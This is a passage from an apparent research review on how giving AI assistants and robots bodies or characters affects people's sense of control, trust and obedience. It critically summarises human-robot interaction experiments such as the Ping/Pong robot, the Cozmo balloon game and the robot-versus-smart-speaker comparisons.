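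The robot experiment can't settle this, because it varied intelligence and location together. One story described an intelligent system inside the robot, and the other described a simple system outside it. Neither group heard about an intelligent system outside the body, which is what today's assistants are. A better test would describe the same neural network to everyone, but tell half the participants that it ran in the torso and the other half that it ran in a data centre.

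The task is also an uncertain measure of what people believe. Stenzel and colleagues acknowledge in the 2014 paper that metronomes and waving toy cats have produced the effect too, which suggests that it may only reflect something happening on the other side of the table. *Neuroimaging of the joint Simon effect with believed biological and non-biological co-actors* found the effect whether people thought their partner was a human or a computer. *Effect of virtual interactions through avatar agents on the joint Simon effect*, a 2025 study, describes the mechanism as still unclear after two decades of research.

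The effect in the robot study was small, averaging 5 milliseconds across both groups, and it didn't correlate with how close people said they felt to the robot. Reaction times can show that an explanation can change how people respond to a body, but not where they think its controller is.

### One system in several bodies

Many assistants, including OpenAI's dots, no longer have just one body. Luria, Reig and colleagues (2019), in *Re-embodiment and co-embodiment*, ask whether designers should tie an agent to a single body, as a person is, or take advantage of the alternatives. Researchers now usually distinguish four arrangements:

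- *One-for-one*: one identity has one body, as with a person.
- *One-for-all*: one identity has many bodies at once. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Conversing with Objects toward Fluid Human and Artificial Identities during Life Transitions*, mention Siri, which is present on several devices.
- *Re-embodiment*: one identity moves from body to body, as when a hotel's assistant greets a guest from a robot in the lobby and then continues from a screen in the lift.
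- *Co-embodiment*: two or more identities share a body, as when a single speaker answers in the voices of two characters.

Participants in a study by Luria and colleagues were comfortable with an agent that changed bodies, though they had concerns about situations that required expertise or concentration. So people don't always assume that an agent is confined to the body in front of them, at least when the designer makes the change obvious.

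The arrangement people see need not be the real one. Jackson, Bejarano and colleagues argue in *Design, Performance, and Perception of Robot Identity* (2021) that a robot's identity is a performance, which designers can choose independently of how the software works. A single program can run several robots with their own names and voices. The robots can talk to each other aloud for the benefit of people nearby, although they don't need speech to share information. The developer knows there is one system, but the user can judge only from the names, voices and movements.

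This could lead to the opposite mistake about reach from the one in Kim's experiment, where people thought an assistant had gone when it hadn't. Suppose a family has one robot in the kitchen and another, with a different name and voice, in the hall. Someone might tell the kitchen robot a secret and assume that the hall robot has no access to it. If both run on one system with one memory, that assumption is wrong, and the robots' behaviour might not reveal the mistake.

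Bejarano and Williams (2023) also say that users can't directly observe how bodies and identities are related and have to infer it. *Understanding and Influencing User Mental Models of Robot Identity* (Bejarano and Williams, 2022) summarises an experiment on how they do so. In it, 166 people watched animated storyboards in which a group of robots introduced itself. The 42 versions varied in who spoke, what names the robots used, how they referred to themselves and each other, and how distinct their voices were. People more often concluded that there was one mind in several bodies when the robots shared names, voices or behaviour, and that there were several minds when each robot had its own. Even slight changes affected the answers.

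The storyboards weren't based on a real system, so no answer was right or wrong, but the answers show how little evidence people need to form a view. A company could lead users to think its devices were separate, or were a single system, by changing a few lines of the introduction.

### Trust in the body and trust in the character

Williams, Ayers and colleagues (2021) propose that if people treat a robot's body and its identity as different things, they might trust one more than the other. They call this Deconstructed Trustee Theory and tested it online with 210 people.

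Participants watched a video of two Astrobees, small flying robots that NASA developed for the International Space Station. The yellow one was named Honey and the purple one Bumble. Bumble flew off to work elsewhere, and later the yellow robot reported an air leak. Bumble had discovered the leak in some versions and caused it in others. The report came either in Honey's voice or in Bumble's, as if Bumble had temporarily taken over the yellow body. Participants then rated each body and each identity separately for reliability and capability.

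When Bumble had caused the leak, people lost more trust in Bumble than in the purple body. They also rated the yellow body as less reliable than Honey, the identity that normally occupied it. When Bumble spoke through the yellow body, people were less inclined to see that body as something it made sense to trust at all, at least in terms of capability.

*A Gender-Controlled Replication Study on Deconstructed Trustee Theory* (Bejarano and Williams, 2024) replicated only some of these results. Bejarano and Williams were concerned that "Honey" sounds warm and "Bumble" sounds clumsy, so they used ordinary human names and matched the voices by gender. With 189 new participants, they found strong evidence that an identity that caused a leak again lost more trust than its body did. But there was no longer a general difference between the yellow body and its identity. Participants also lost trust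 in the yellow body when it merely reported the damage, which Bejarano and Williams compare to shooting the messenger.

These results count against the idea that people always take the visible machine to be the whole system. But the questionnaire had separate questions about body and identity, which may have led participants to make a distinction they wouldn't have made on their own. Participants also watched a video rather than interacting with a robot, and their trust ratings don't show where they thought Bumble was or whether they were right about its location.

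Separating the character from the model could also mislead people. If they blame the character, a company could retire an unpopular mascot, put a new one on the same model and win back trust without fixing anything. Jackson and colleagues discuss a similar "scapegoat identity" that takes responsibility for an unpopular action so that people keep thinking well of the wider system. They accept that users who found out might feel deceived and trust the robots less.

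### Two characters in one robot

Moore, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Meet My Sidekick!* with a real robot, the Stretch 3. It has a wheeled base, a camera on top that serves as a head, and an extending arm with a gripper. The analysis covers 36 people in three groups of 12. They were mostly students and very used to computers.

One group met a single character called Ping. Another met Ping and Pong, who both spoke from the head, said "we" and appeared to share control of the whole robot. In a third group, Ping seemed to control the head and base, while Pong seemed to control the arm. Here Pong spoke from a cheap speaker on the robot's wrist, and the wrist moved slightly as Pong talked. Pong's voice was a slightly higher version of Ping's. The dialogue was otherwise almost the same across groups.

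The robot first encouraged participants during a dull data-entry job. It then made deliberate mistakes in two tasks with blocks. In the sorting task it failed to pick up one block and dropped another off the side of the table, which didn't affect the participant's own work. In the arranging task it swept everybody's blocks off the table and had to ask for help. Afterwards, participants marked the parts of the robot that each character occupied and said who was to blame.

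With divided control, 9 of 12 people placed Ping in the head and Pong in the gripper. With shared control, 7 of 12 did the same, although both voices came from the head. This may be because Pong was always the one who talked about handling the blocks. People may therefore place a character where it seems to act, and not only where its voice comes from. A mascot that often talked about the user's inbox might likewise seem to reach beyond its screen, but the experiment didn't test this, since the robot had only visible parts to talk about.

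Blame for the sorting mistakes followed a similar pattern. Eight of 12 people blamed Pong alone when control was divided, and 8 of 12 blamed both characters when it was shared. Everyone who had met only Ping blamed Ping. The groups differed in the same direction for the arranging mistake, but the difference wasn't significant. Moore and colleagues think this was because the base turned as the arm swept the blocks away, so both characters seemed to be involved.

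Whether any of this was false confidence depends on what participants meant. No separate Pong controlled the arm, so anyone who literally believed one did was wrong about how the robot worked. But people can say that a puppet lives in a box without believing it. The marking task let participants choose only parts of the robot, so it couldn't show whether they thought both characters ran on a computer elsewhere.

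The arrangement had no clear effect on how warm, competent or trustworthy people found the characters. Moore and colleagues then swapped the answers of four participants who had probably confused the two similar names. In this second analysis, Pong's reliability rating fell from 4.53 to 3.10 after the mistakes, while Ping's showed no significant change. They call this result preliminary, which is appropriate because it appeared only after they altered some of the data.

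They nevertheless suggest that designers could give a smaller, specialised character the tasks most likely to fail, so that people go on trusting the rest of the robot. This would help if the arm were the only unreliable part. But if the same software runs both the arm and the head, a software fault could affect either, and an owner who had learned to be careful only with Pong would not be prepared when Ping went wrong.

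## Experiments that measure how much control people feel

The theories differ most on whether a body makes a system seem controllable. Researchers have tested this mainly by changing the body or the partner and asking people how much control they felt. A few have used indirect measures, such as judgements of time.

### Four bodies for one car assistant

Some Chinese cars have embodied assistants. NIO's is a round physical head on the dashboard, and XiaoPeng's is a humanlike character on the screen. *Driving With Agents* (Cheng, Meng and colleagues, 2022) compared such designs in a study of 116 licensed drivers, mostly young people from a university campus. Each drove about four kilometres in a simulator and asked the assistant aloud to find music, change the route and send a message to a friend.

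The researchers randomly assigned each driver to one of four assistants. The character was either just a head or a full body, and it appeared either on a tablet or as a small model on the dashboard. All four had the same voice, facial expressions and functions. This was another Wizard of Oz study, with an experimenter secretly operating the assistant. Afterwards the drivers rated, from 1 to 7, how far using the system had been "completely up to me" and how much control they felt over it.

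| Average perceived control | On the screen | On the dashboard | Change from screen to dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 5.52 | 5.89 | +0.37 |
| Full figure | 6.13 | 5.50 | −0.63 |
| Mean of the two rows | 5.83 | 5.70 | −0.13 |

A main effect is the average difference one feature makes across the versions of the other, and neither feature had one here. Moving the assistant to the dashboard lowered perceived control by an average of only 0.13, and giving it a full figure raised perceived control by 0.11. From these averages alone, a reader would conclude that the body made no difference.

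But the averages are small because two larger changes cancel out. The move to the dashboard went with more perceived control for the head and less for the full figure. The gap between these two changes, called an interaction, was a full point and statistically significant (p = 0.011). When Cheng and colleagues tested each character separately, only the drop for the full figure was significant, so the rise for the head may be due to chance. The drop was about two-thirds of a standard deviation, a fairly large effect.

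The left-hand column, which shows the on-screen results, is probably more relevant to mascots such as Muse's. Drivers with the full figure rated their control 0.61 higher than drivers with the head. Cheng and colleagues do not report testing this difference. With about 29 people in each group, it would probably just reach statistical significance, but a comparison chosen after seeing the results is only suggestive.

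Cheng and colleagues suggest that a full figure on the dashboard felt to drivers like another person who wanted a say in the driving. This fits the theory that people perceive a body as another agent, but the study didn't ask drivers whether the figure seemed to have aims. The theory also doesn't explain why the full figure on the screen received the highest rating. A simpler possibility is that the dashboard figure got in the way. It was 114 millimetres tall, about twice the height of the head, so its size could explain its effect as well as its limbs.

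The setting may matter too. Cheng and colleagues cite one experiment in which a humanlike helper made players feel that computer games were less their own, and another in which humanlike design reduced people's feeling of losing control over a smart home. They think a strong sense of "another person" does harm where people want to be in charge, such as when driving. This would explain the mixed results, but their experiment tested only driving.

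All the drivers had the same actual control, since every assistant could do the same things and the same kind of hidden operator ran it. Yet they felt different amounts of control, so some of them must have misjudged how much they had.

However, the ratings can't show which group misjudged its control, because no one can say what the correct score for this assistant would have been on the scale from 1 to 7. The full figure on the screen may have made drivers overconfident, or the one on the dashboard may have made them needlessly doubtful. The experiment also had no voice-only group, so it can't show whether having a body raised or lowered the ratings. The drivers only asked for music, directions and messages, and never had to stop the assistant from doing something they didn't want.

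### A partner that might act first

Many agents can act before their user does. In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020) used a balloon game to study how this affects people.

A balloon grew on a screen until it reached a pin and burst. Players started with 2,500 points and could stop the balloon by tapping a cube. They lost up to 60 points for stopping it early, as little as one for stopping it late, and between 80 and 100 if it burst. Waiting could therefore save points, but it was risky because the balloon sped up at unpredictable moments. After each round, players rated how much control they had felt over the outcome, from 1 (none) to 8 (full).

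In half the rounds, people played alone while Cozmo, a small wheeled robot, moved away and went to sleep. In the others, Cozmo woke up and sat beside its own cube, and it could also stop the balloon. If it did, the player lost nothing. The researchers had programmed Cozmo to stop the balloon late, and only in some of these rounds.

The main comparison covers only the rounds in which the player stopped the balloon and Cozmo did not act. A coloured dot on the screen showed who had tapped first, so players knew that they had caused the result and that the robot had done nothing.

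| Experiment | People analysed | Control when solely responsible | Control when something else could also stop the balloon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Cozmo | 30 | 6.50 | 6.23 |
| 2: a faulty air pump | 30 | 5.82 | 5.72 |
| 3: Cozmo on one day, a human on another | 26 | 6.58 | 6.28 |

The drops in how much control players felt were significant in the first and third experiments (p = 0.002 and p = 0.004). In the third, the drop was about the same with the robot as with the human, whose face the players couldn't see. Bad results don't explain the drop either, since players in the first experiment lost slightly fewer points per round when Cozmo was there.

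The second experiment tested whether any object that could end the round would have this effect. Players used either a new pump, which kept going until the balloon burst, or an old one, which might break down first and save their points as Cozmo had. The old pump made no significant difference to their ratings. According to Ciardo and colleagues, people planning an action also imagine what a partner might be about to do, which interferes with their own choice and makes the result feel less like theirs. This doesn't happen with a pump, because it doesn't plan actions.

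The difference between the robot and the pump is less certain than it looks. The pump lowered the ratings by 0.10 and the robot by 0.27, but the researchers don't report a test of whether those two drops differ. Different people took part in each experiment, and those in the pump experiment gave lower ratings throughout. The players had also heard that Cozmo was trying to improve its score, so the robot, unlike the pump, was a rival with something to lose.

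No one played against the same program without a robot, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of a body. Ciardo and colleagues mention earlier studies with the same kind of game, in which people felt less control because they believed they were playing with another human. The partner was really a computer, represented only by a picture. Believing that another player may act seems to be enough to reduce people's feeling of control, at least when they think that player is human.

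Whether the players were wrong is also debatable. Their tap worked just as well with Cozmo awake, which suggests that they underestimated their control. But Cozmo could have ended the round at any moment late in the game, so players shared control over how the game went, and a slightly lower rating may be fair. However, the old pump could also end the round, and it hardly affected the ratings.

Feeling less control doesn't necessarily make people more careful. Ciardo and colleagues warn that people may hold back in an emergency if a robot is there, as bystanders do in a crowd. By the same reasoning, owners of a misbehaving agent might wait for it to correct itself. We can't tell from the balloon game whether owners would do this.

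### Feeling agency over a robot's own actions

Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues (2022), from the same laboratory in Genoa, report in *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency* that people felt some agency over a humanoid robot's key presses. This seems at first to conflict with the previous experiment's result.

Some experiments infer how much control people feel from a measure called intentional binding, instead of asking them directly. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014), a review, describes the method. A person watches a fast clock hand, presses a key whenever they like and hears a tone a moment later. They then report where the hand was at the press or at the tone. People tend to place a voluntary press too late and its tone too early, so the gap between them seems shorter than it was. If something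 else moves their finger, the gap seems longer than it was. Many researchers therefore treat a shortened gap as a sign that the person felt they had caused the tone.

In the experiment by Roselli and colleagues, people did this task both alone and with iCub, a robot with a humanlike body and hands. When iCub was there, it pressed the key and the person reported when it did so. A tone followed each press after a quarter of a second in some blocks of trials but not in others. If people report a later time for the press when a tone follows, their estimate has shifted towards the tone.

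Among the 31 people analysed, the average shift was about 15 milliseconds. The statistical model's coefficients imply a shift of about 19 milliseconds for people's own presses and 11 for the robot's. Roselli and colleagues treat the two as comparable because the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.05), which is a generous reading of a borderline result from a small group. The shift for the robot's presses was larger in people who had scored higher beforehand on a questionnaire about attributing intentions to robots.

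It is harder to say what the shift measures, because nobody thought they were pressing iCub's key. If binding still appears, people may be sharing in the robot's agency, as Roselli and colleagues believe, or they may simply see a strong connection between a cause and its effect, whoever provides the cause. Their explanation of the questionnaire result is close to this second view. They suggest that people who see the robot as acting on purpose link its press more firmly to the tone.

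Ciardo and colleagues distinguish authorship, the feeling of having done something, from the feeling of control. They associate binding with authorship and use direct ratings for control. Limerick and colleagues also distinguish a low-level feeling of agency from a considered judgement about who did what. They add that binding may not suit interactions that last much longer than the fractions of a second it usually covers. An AI agent may work on one job for hours, and a shift of 11 milliseconds is almost no evidence of whether its owner expects to be able to stop it.

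The two experiments measured different things, so they don't really conflict. In one, people rated their control over their own action when a robot might have acted first. In the other, people judged when a robot's action had happened. Both results would make sense if people respond to a robot partly as they do to a person.

Roselli and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with Cozmo in which binding appeared for tones that followed the robot's physical actions but not its digital ones. They think people can mentally simulate a movement more easily than a command inside a computer. If this is right, any sense of agency people get from an agent's actions would be stronger for what it does with its body than for what it does through an email account.

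### Control that people only seemed to have

The best evidence that people can feel control they don't have comes from an experiment in which the avatar represented its users and no AI was involved. In *Virtual Co-Embodiment* (2020), Fribourg, Ogawa and colleagues put two people into one virtual body, and the researchers knew exactly how much control each person had.

The 24 participants, all men, worked in pairs. Each wore a headset and saw the shared body as if it were his own. The position of its right hand was a weighted average of the positions of the two men's right hands. With 25% control, for example, a man saw the hand a quarter of the way from his partner's hand to his own, and with 0% his movements had no effect.

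In each trial, which took about three seconds, the hand had to touch one of four spheres. In one version of the task, each man chose a sphere for himself. In a second, a halo marked the sphere for both of them. In a third, they also had to follow a marked path to it. After every trial, each man rated how much he had felt in control, from 1 to 7. The figures below come from straight lines the researchers fitted to these ratings.

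| Real control | Free choice of sphere | Marked sphere | Marked sphere and path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.8 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| 100% | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.9 |

On the whole, people judged their control well, and their ratings rose steadily with the control they really had in all three versions. The clearest error is in the top row, where a man with no control typically gave a rating of nearly 3 when a sphere was marked, instead of the lowest rating, 1. His partner was aiming at the same place, so the hand went where he expected, and he moved his own arm much as he would have with full control. One participant said that when a trial went very well, he sometimes wondered whether he had moved the arm himself.

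The size of the error is uncertain. Some people avoid the ends of any scale, which may be why ratings didn't reach 1 even in the free task. The difference between the marked sphere and the free task, a little over one point, is a better estimate of the illusion. Some of the men may also have taken "in control" to mean "the hand did what I wanted", and in that sense their rating was true.

An agent might create the same feeling if it usually does what its user would have chosen anyway. The user would have little reason to notice that their instructions made no difference until the agent did something they hadn't chosen. Limerick and colleagues cite a similar result from a simpler set-up, in which people felt they had caused an event because it matched their prediction, even though something else had caused it. But no one has shown this with a mascot. Fribourg and colleagues propose using an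 autonomous agent as a partner in future experiments. Everyone in their own study had the same kind of virtual body, so it can't show that the body caused the illusion.

The men could also watch the hand as it moved, which is probably why they judged their control so well. They reported less control the farther the virtual hand was from their own. Someone whose agent runs on a remote server and is negotiating with a utility company has nothing comparable to watch.

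People differed in how easily they made the mistake. Those who generally believed that their own actions determine what happens to them were more sensitive to changes in their control, and in the tasks with a marked sphere they reported less control when they had none. This doesn't fit the idea that confident people are the most at risk. However, this general belief isn't the same as feeling powerful, and a sample of 24 men is too small to settle the question.

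In *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave people false beliefs about who was controlling a character. They had 24 people each interview four virtual humans, asking the same five questions each time. Before each interview, the researchers truthfully told participants whether a person or a computer was controlling the character. In two of the four interviews, they switched the controller after the second answer without telling the participant.

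Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that people changed their minds about who was in control after the controller switched. After learning that the controller might have changed, participants watched recordings of the interviews and used a slider to show who they thought was in control at each moment. Their judgements still depended heavily on what the researchers had told them at the start. However, the cues were faint because the "computer" played recordings of the same experimenter who controlled the character live, with her voice and gestures.

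This experiment measured participants' beliefs about the controller and didn't ask how much control they had. It is still relevant to robots that staff can take over remotely. An owner who learned on the first day that a program runs the robot might still assume this while an employee is looking through its cameras. The mistake could affect what the owner reveals. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which people were more willing to disclose information to a virtual interviewer when they thought a computer controlled it.

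### Robots that might refuse

Other studies measure how threatened people feel. They mostly vary what people believe about a machine's independence and keep its appearance the same.

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed people in the United States a video of robots doing various tasks. Some viewers learned that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. The first group saw robots in general as a greater threat to jobs, resources and safety, and to what makes humans distinctive. They were also more negative about robots and more opposed to robotics research.

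Someone who hears that a machine can ignore orders has good reason to feel less safe around it, so this result isn't evidence of a mistake. Both groups watched robots with bodies, which means the difference came from what they were told about the robots.

What people are told about characters in virtual reality can similarly affect how they react to them. In *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind* (2017), Stein and Ohler showed everyone the same recorded scene and changed only who they said was controlling the characters. People found the scene eerier when they believed the characters were autonomous AI.

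In a later laboratory study, *Stay back, clever thing!* (Liebold, Ohler and Stein, 2019), 125 people met a virtual agent that they believed was a fully autonomous system for assessing personality. How much control they felt in the situation helped predict how threatened they felt, and those who felt more threatened disliked the system more. The study is correlational, so people who already felt uneasy may have reported less control as a result.

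People can feel torn about autonomous robots as well as threatened by them. In *Robocalypse?*, an experiment with 163 German students, those who read about a more autonomous robot said they felt more torn about it than those who read about a less autonomous one, but they didn't list more conflicting thoughts and feelings.

None of these studies compared systems with and without a body. They suggest that people feel less secure when they believe a system acts on its own, so a body may lower perceived control only if it gives that impression. A humanoid robot that moves unprompted might seem to act on its own more than a plush cloud that waits on the screen, even if the agent behind the cloud is far more autonomous.

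### How large the effects are, and which beliefs were false

The studies used different rating scales, but dividing each difference by the full range of its scale allows a rough comparison.

| Comparison | Change in perceived control, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|
| Cozmo able to act, against playing alone (Ciardo and colleagues) | 4% lower |
| Full figure on the dashboard, against the same figure on a screen (Cheng and colleagues) | 11% lower |
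| Full figure on a screen, against a head on a screen (Cheng and colleagues) | 10% higher |
| Marked sphere against free choice, both with no real control (Fribourg and colleagues) | about 20% higher |
| Full real control against none (Fribourg and colleagues) | 63% to 81% higher, depending on the task |

When physical bodies had a significant effect, they lowered perceived control. The only sign that a visual body raises it is the untested comparison between two on-screen characters. This evidence suggests that a robot in the room is more likely to slightly reduce people's sense of control than to inflate it, while the effect of an on-screen mascot remains unclear. Bodies also affect perceived control much less than real control does, at least when people can immediately see what their actions do.

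Few of these experiments can show whether the feelings of control were false. Cheng and colleagues kept actual control equal but had no correct rating to compare the answers with. Fribourg and colleagues had one, since they knew when a participant had no control, but everyone shared the same type of body. Zhang and colleagues knew who was controlling each character but asked a different question. None of the researchers compared a body with no body while knowing how much control people had, and none asked people to stop an agent in the middle of a job and then say whether it had stopped.

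## Experiments on trust, obedience and reliance

A person can have either trust or perceived control without the other, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, an airline passenger trusts the pilot but has no influence over the plane, while a driving instructor with a second brake pedal has a lot of control over the car but may not trust the learner.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their aims when they are uncertain and vulnerable. People may rely on a system because they feel unable to steer it. Someone who can't follow what an agent is doing across a dozen websites might leave it to get on with the job. They would be relying on the agent heavily while feeling little control over it, so a higher trust score for an embodied system doesn't mean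 that the body makes it seem controllable.

Trust results are still informative. If people trust a system more when only its appearance has changed, they are reacting to something that doesn't affect how well it works. Trust also affects whether people use the control they have, since someone who assumes the agent knows best is unlikely to press a stop button.

Obedience differs from trust and reliance because people can do what a machine asks out of politeness or habit, even when they think poorly of its judgement.

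### What the reviews counted

*The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) surveyed 33 experiments comparing robots in the room, robots on video and virtual characters. Robots in the room were generally more persuasive, and people saw them more favourably. Robots on video had no such advantage over virtual characters, which suggests physical presence matters more than being a physical machine. If so, we can infer little from these benefits about a mascot on a phone.

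McDonnell and Mutlu describe a 2008 experiment by Kiesler and colleagues as the most comprehensive comparison of this kind. People responded most favourably to a robot in the room, followed in order by a life-size video of the robot, a life-size projection of a virtual version, and the virtual robot on a computer screen.

The handbook figure of 78.5%, mentioned at the start, originally comes from Deng, Mutlu and Matarić (2019). *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* reviewed 65 experiments, looking at how people perceived the agent and how well they did the task. The results were solely positive for the physical body in 63.1% of the experiments and "mixed positive" in another 15.4%, which add up to 78.5%.

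The combined figure counts an experiment as a success if either perception or task performance improved. It is therefore higher than the figure for either measure alone, and makes the physical body look more dependable than it was. On perception, 43 of 57 experiments (75.4%) favoured the physical body. On task performance, 37 favoured it (71%), 12 were neutral and 3 went against it. The review says that 57 experiments measured performance, but these counts add up to 52.

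Combining the results also hides some of the unfavorable ones. In seven experiments, people had a worse impression of the physical agent, yet the review classed only four of the 65 experiments as negative, even counting those with mixed results. It must therefore have classed at least three of the seven as neutral or positive overall.

The problem gets worse with more measures. If a body made no difference and a researcher tested ten unrelated measures at the usual 5% threshold, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would show a significant difference by luck. A tally also gives a study of 20 people the same weight as one of 200, and 24 of the 65 experiments had fewer than 30 participants.

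Trust was only one of many perceptions that these experiments measured, along with liking, rapport and perceived intelligence, so the 78.5% doesn't show how often a body increased trust, or how often the added trust was a mistake. If people work better with a physical robot, some extra trust in it may be justified.

Deng and colleagues also think that the body matters most at first. As people spend time with a robot, they see what it can do and adjust their expectations. This experience should help with abilities the owner can observe, such as whether the robot can lift a box, but it would do much less to correct a mistaken belief about what an agent does on a server.

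*Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024) cites two meta-analyses, which combine the sizes of effects across studies. The first, by Roesler and colleagues (2021), covered 78 studies and about 6,000 people. It found that humanlike design had a medium-sized positive effect on how people responded to robots, including how much they trusted them. The second covered robots, chatbots and other AI in customer service, with 108 samples and about 11,000 people, and also found that people trusted humanlike agents more.

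These are better grounds for expecting an effect than a tally, but they concern how humanlike an agent is rather than whether it has a body. A chatbot can converse like a human without having a face, and a robot vacuum cleaner has a body but is hardly humanlike.

### Doing what a robot asks

Researchers often cite an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues (2011) for the power of physical presence. A robot asked people to move some books and then made odd requests, such as throwing books in the rubbish. People were more likely to comply when the robot was in the room than when it appeared on a screen.

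Those who complied may have trusted the robot's judgement, but they may instead have assumed that the researchers wanted the books gone, or found it awkward to refuse a robot standing beside them. The result suggests that a robot in the room has more social influence than one on a screen, though Holbrook and colleagues note that the general advantage of physical robots hasn't replicated consistently.

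*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) tested obedience with prompts adapted from Stanley Milgram's experiments. Participants practised finding military vehicles in blurry radar images while a coach called Alex gave them feedback. They could ask to move on to a test whenever they felt ready. The first four times they asked, Alex urged them to keep practising, and the last of these prompts called it "absolutely essential". There was no test. The researchers wanted to know how long people would keep practising after first asking to stop.

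The coach, Alex, was either a woman, a small humanoid robot called Nao, or a Roomba with a new shell and a camera on top. Alex was either in the room or on live video. The analysis covers 60 people, ten for each combination.

People carried on for an average of 936 seconds with a coach in the room and 700 seconds with one on video. This difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054), but just reached it (p = 0.047) after the researchers allowed for how long each person had practised before asking to stop. The number of images people examined didn't differ significantly. The averages combine human and robot coaches, so they don't isolate the effect of having a robot in the room.

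Whether the coach was human mattered far more than what the robot looked like. People carried on for 1,292 seconds with the woman, 574 with Nao and 588 with the Roomba. A second study tested 91 US Air Force cadets, with every coach in the room, and added Baxter, a humanoid robot about six feet tall. The cadets were no more obedient to Baxter than to the smaller robots. They carried on for 469 seconds with Baxter, 527 with Nao, 685 with the Roomba and 1,656 with a human coach. Across both studies, people worked roughly ten extra minutes for a robot.

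Some participants obeyed without much trust in their coach. Several complained afterwards that the coach's feedback hadn't helped them learn the task. Haring and colleagues suggest that the unhelpful feedback weakened the robots' authority, while social pressure may have compensated for it when the coach was human.

The first study also includes an accidental observation about privacy. An experimenter watched every session through a webcam, which nobody had mentioned to the participants. They seemed unaware that anyone could see and hear them, and some talked back to the robot in strong language. The researchers didn't ask participants whether they suspected they were being watched, or compare this between coaches, so we can't tell whether a robot made people less likely to suspect a camera.

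In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) staged an emergency in which a robot showed people which way to go. All 26 participants followed it, although it had guided half of them badly minutes earlier.

This is strong evidence that people will rely on a robot after seeing it fail. But everyone in the experiment had a robot to follow, so it can't show that the robot's body was the reason. People also tend to follow illuminated exit signs without questioning them. To find out what the body adds, researchers would have to give some people the same bad directions from a sign or a loudspeaker.

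### Robots against smart speakers

Two experiments compared a robot with a smart speaker in person. In *How Embodiment Shapes Trust and Engagement* (Biswas and Murray, 2026), 71 people played rock-paper-scissors against both Pepper, a humanoid robot, and Amazon's assistant Alexa. They gave Pepper an average trust score of 4.18 and Alexa 3.87, a modest gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. Engagement differed more, at 4.30 for Pepper and 3.65 for Alexa.

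Participants said Pepper's gestures and expressions made the game feel fairer. They liked Alexa for being predictable and efficient, but some found it manipulative at times. Pepper and Alexa also have different software and voices, and many people already have opinions about the Alexa brand, so any of these differences could explain the higher trust.

The most relevant finding is that participants worried more about privacy with Alexa than with Pepper, which Biswas and Murray attribute to Alexa's lack of a body and its reliance on the cloud. Pepper has cameras and microphones and can also connect to the internet. If people worried less about Pepper because its body made it seem self-contained, that would be false confidence only if Pepper was collecting or sending as much data as Alexa, which the comparison of trust scores can't show.

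In *Seeing eye to eye*, Robb, Lopes and colleagues (2023) kept much more the same between conditions. They asked 31 people, nearly all students, to deal with a simulated fire on an offshore energy platform. An assistant reported what was happening and asked which of four remote robots to send. In one session the assistant was a Furhat, a robot head with a projected face, which looked at the participant or the screen and showed emotions such as fear when the alarm went off. In the other it was a Google Home speaker. Both had the same male voice, and a hidden operator chose their lines from the same script.

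After each session, participants filled in a 14-item trust questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The robot averaged 83.55 and the speaker 83.02, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.716). But when the researchers asked at the end which assistant people would trust more in an emergency, seventeen chose the robot, seven chose the speaker and seven chose neither, a significant preference for the robot (p = 0.040).

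Robb and colleagues offer several explanations for this split. Rating an assistant just after using it may be a different task from ranking two assistants side by side. The final question was about emergencies, while the questionnaire covered trust in general. They also used a short version of the questionnaire to avoid tiring people, which made it less precise.

The final question may also have created some of the preference it measured, because people who are asked about two assistants they have used will look for a difference. Some participants said that one assistant had been faster or had understood them better, although both worked in the same way, and they disagreed about which one it was.

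People did answer the robot faster than the speaker, taking a median of 4.4 seconds rather than 5.0 when the assistant asked for a decision. The researchers see this as a benefit, since speed matters in a fire. But they didn't score the quality of the decisions, so people may have answered faster because they were paying more attention or because they thought less.

Seven people said they were comfortable talking to the robot and four were uneasy. One found the human face reassuring, while another trusted the speaker more because it looked like part of a computer and "everyone trusts computers". Opposite reactions like these would partly cancel out in an average, as in Kim and McGill's experiments on powerful and powerless people.

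Haresamudram and colleagues compared a robot with a speaker on a much larger scale and found no effect on trust. They recruited 800 people online and got usable answers from 785. Each watched a three-minute video in which a woman planned a holiday with a travel assistant called Otto. Otto was either a speaker with a ring of lights or a humanoid robot with glowing eyes and mouth, and had one of four voices.

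The researchers measured trust on two scales, one for qualities people look for in each other, such as competence, goodwill and integrity, and one for qualities they look for in a tool, such as reliability. The body made no significant difference on either scale. One of the voices, a human recording edited to sound robotic, irritated listeners, so the researchers left it out of the main analysis. Including it did not change the result.

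This study had more participants than most, but its design limits what it can rule out. Everyone saw Otto on a screen rather than in person. Otto also made no mistakes, and trust was high in every group, which left little room for a body to raise it further. Participants rated the speaker as slightly more humanlike than the robot, the opposite of what designers usually expect from a robot body, so a more convincing humanoid might have produced a different result.

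### Famous, familiar and emotional faces

Changing whose face an agent has seems to affect trust more consistently. In *Celebrity-as-a-Service*, Yuan, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied digital twins of celebrities, which are avatars that copy a specific person. Companies have begun to use them to talk to customers. In two experiments, people thought an agent was more capable, benevolent and trustworthy when it looked like a celebrity, whether an AI or a human controlled it. They also reacted less badly to its mistakes.

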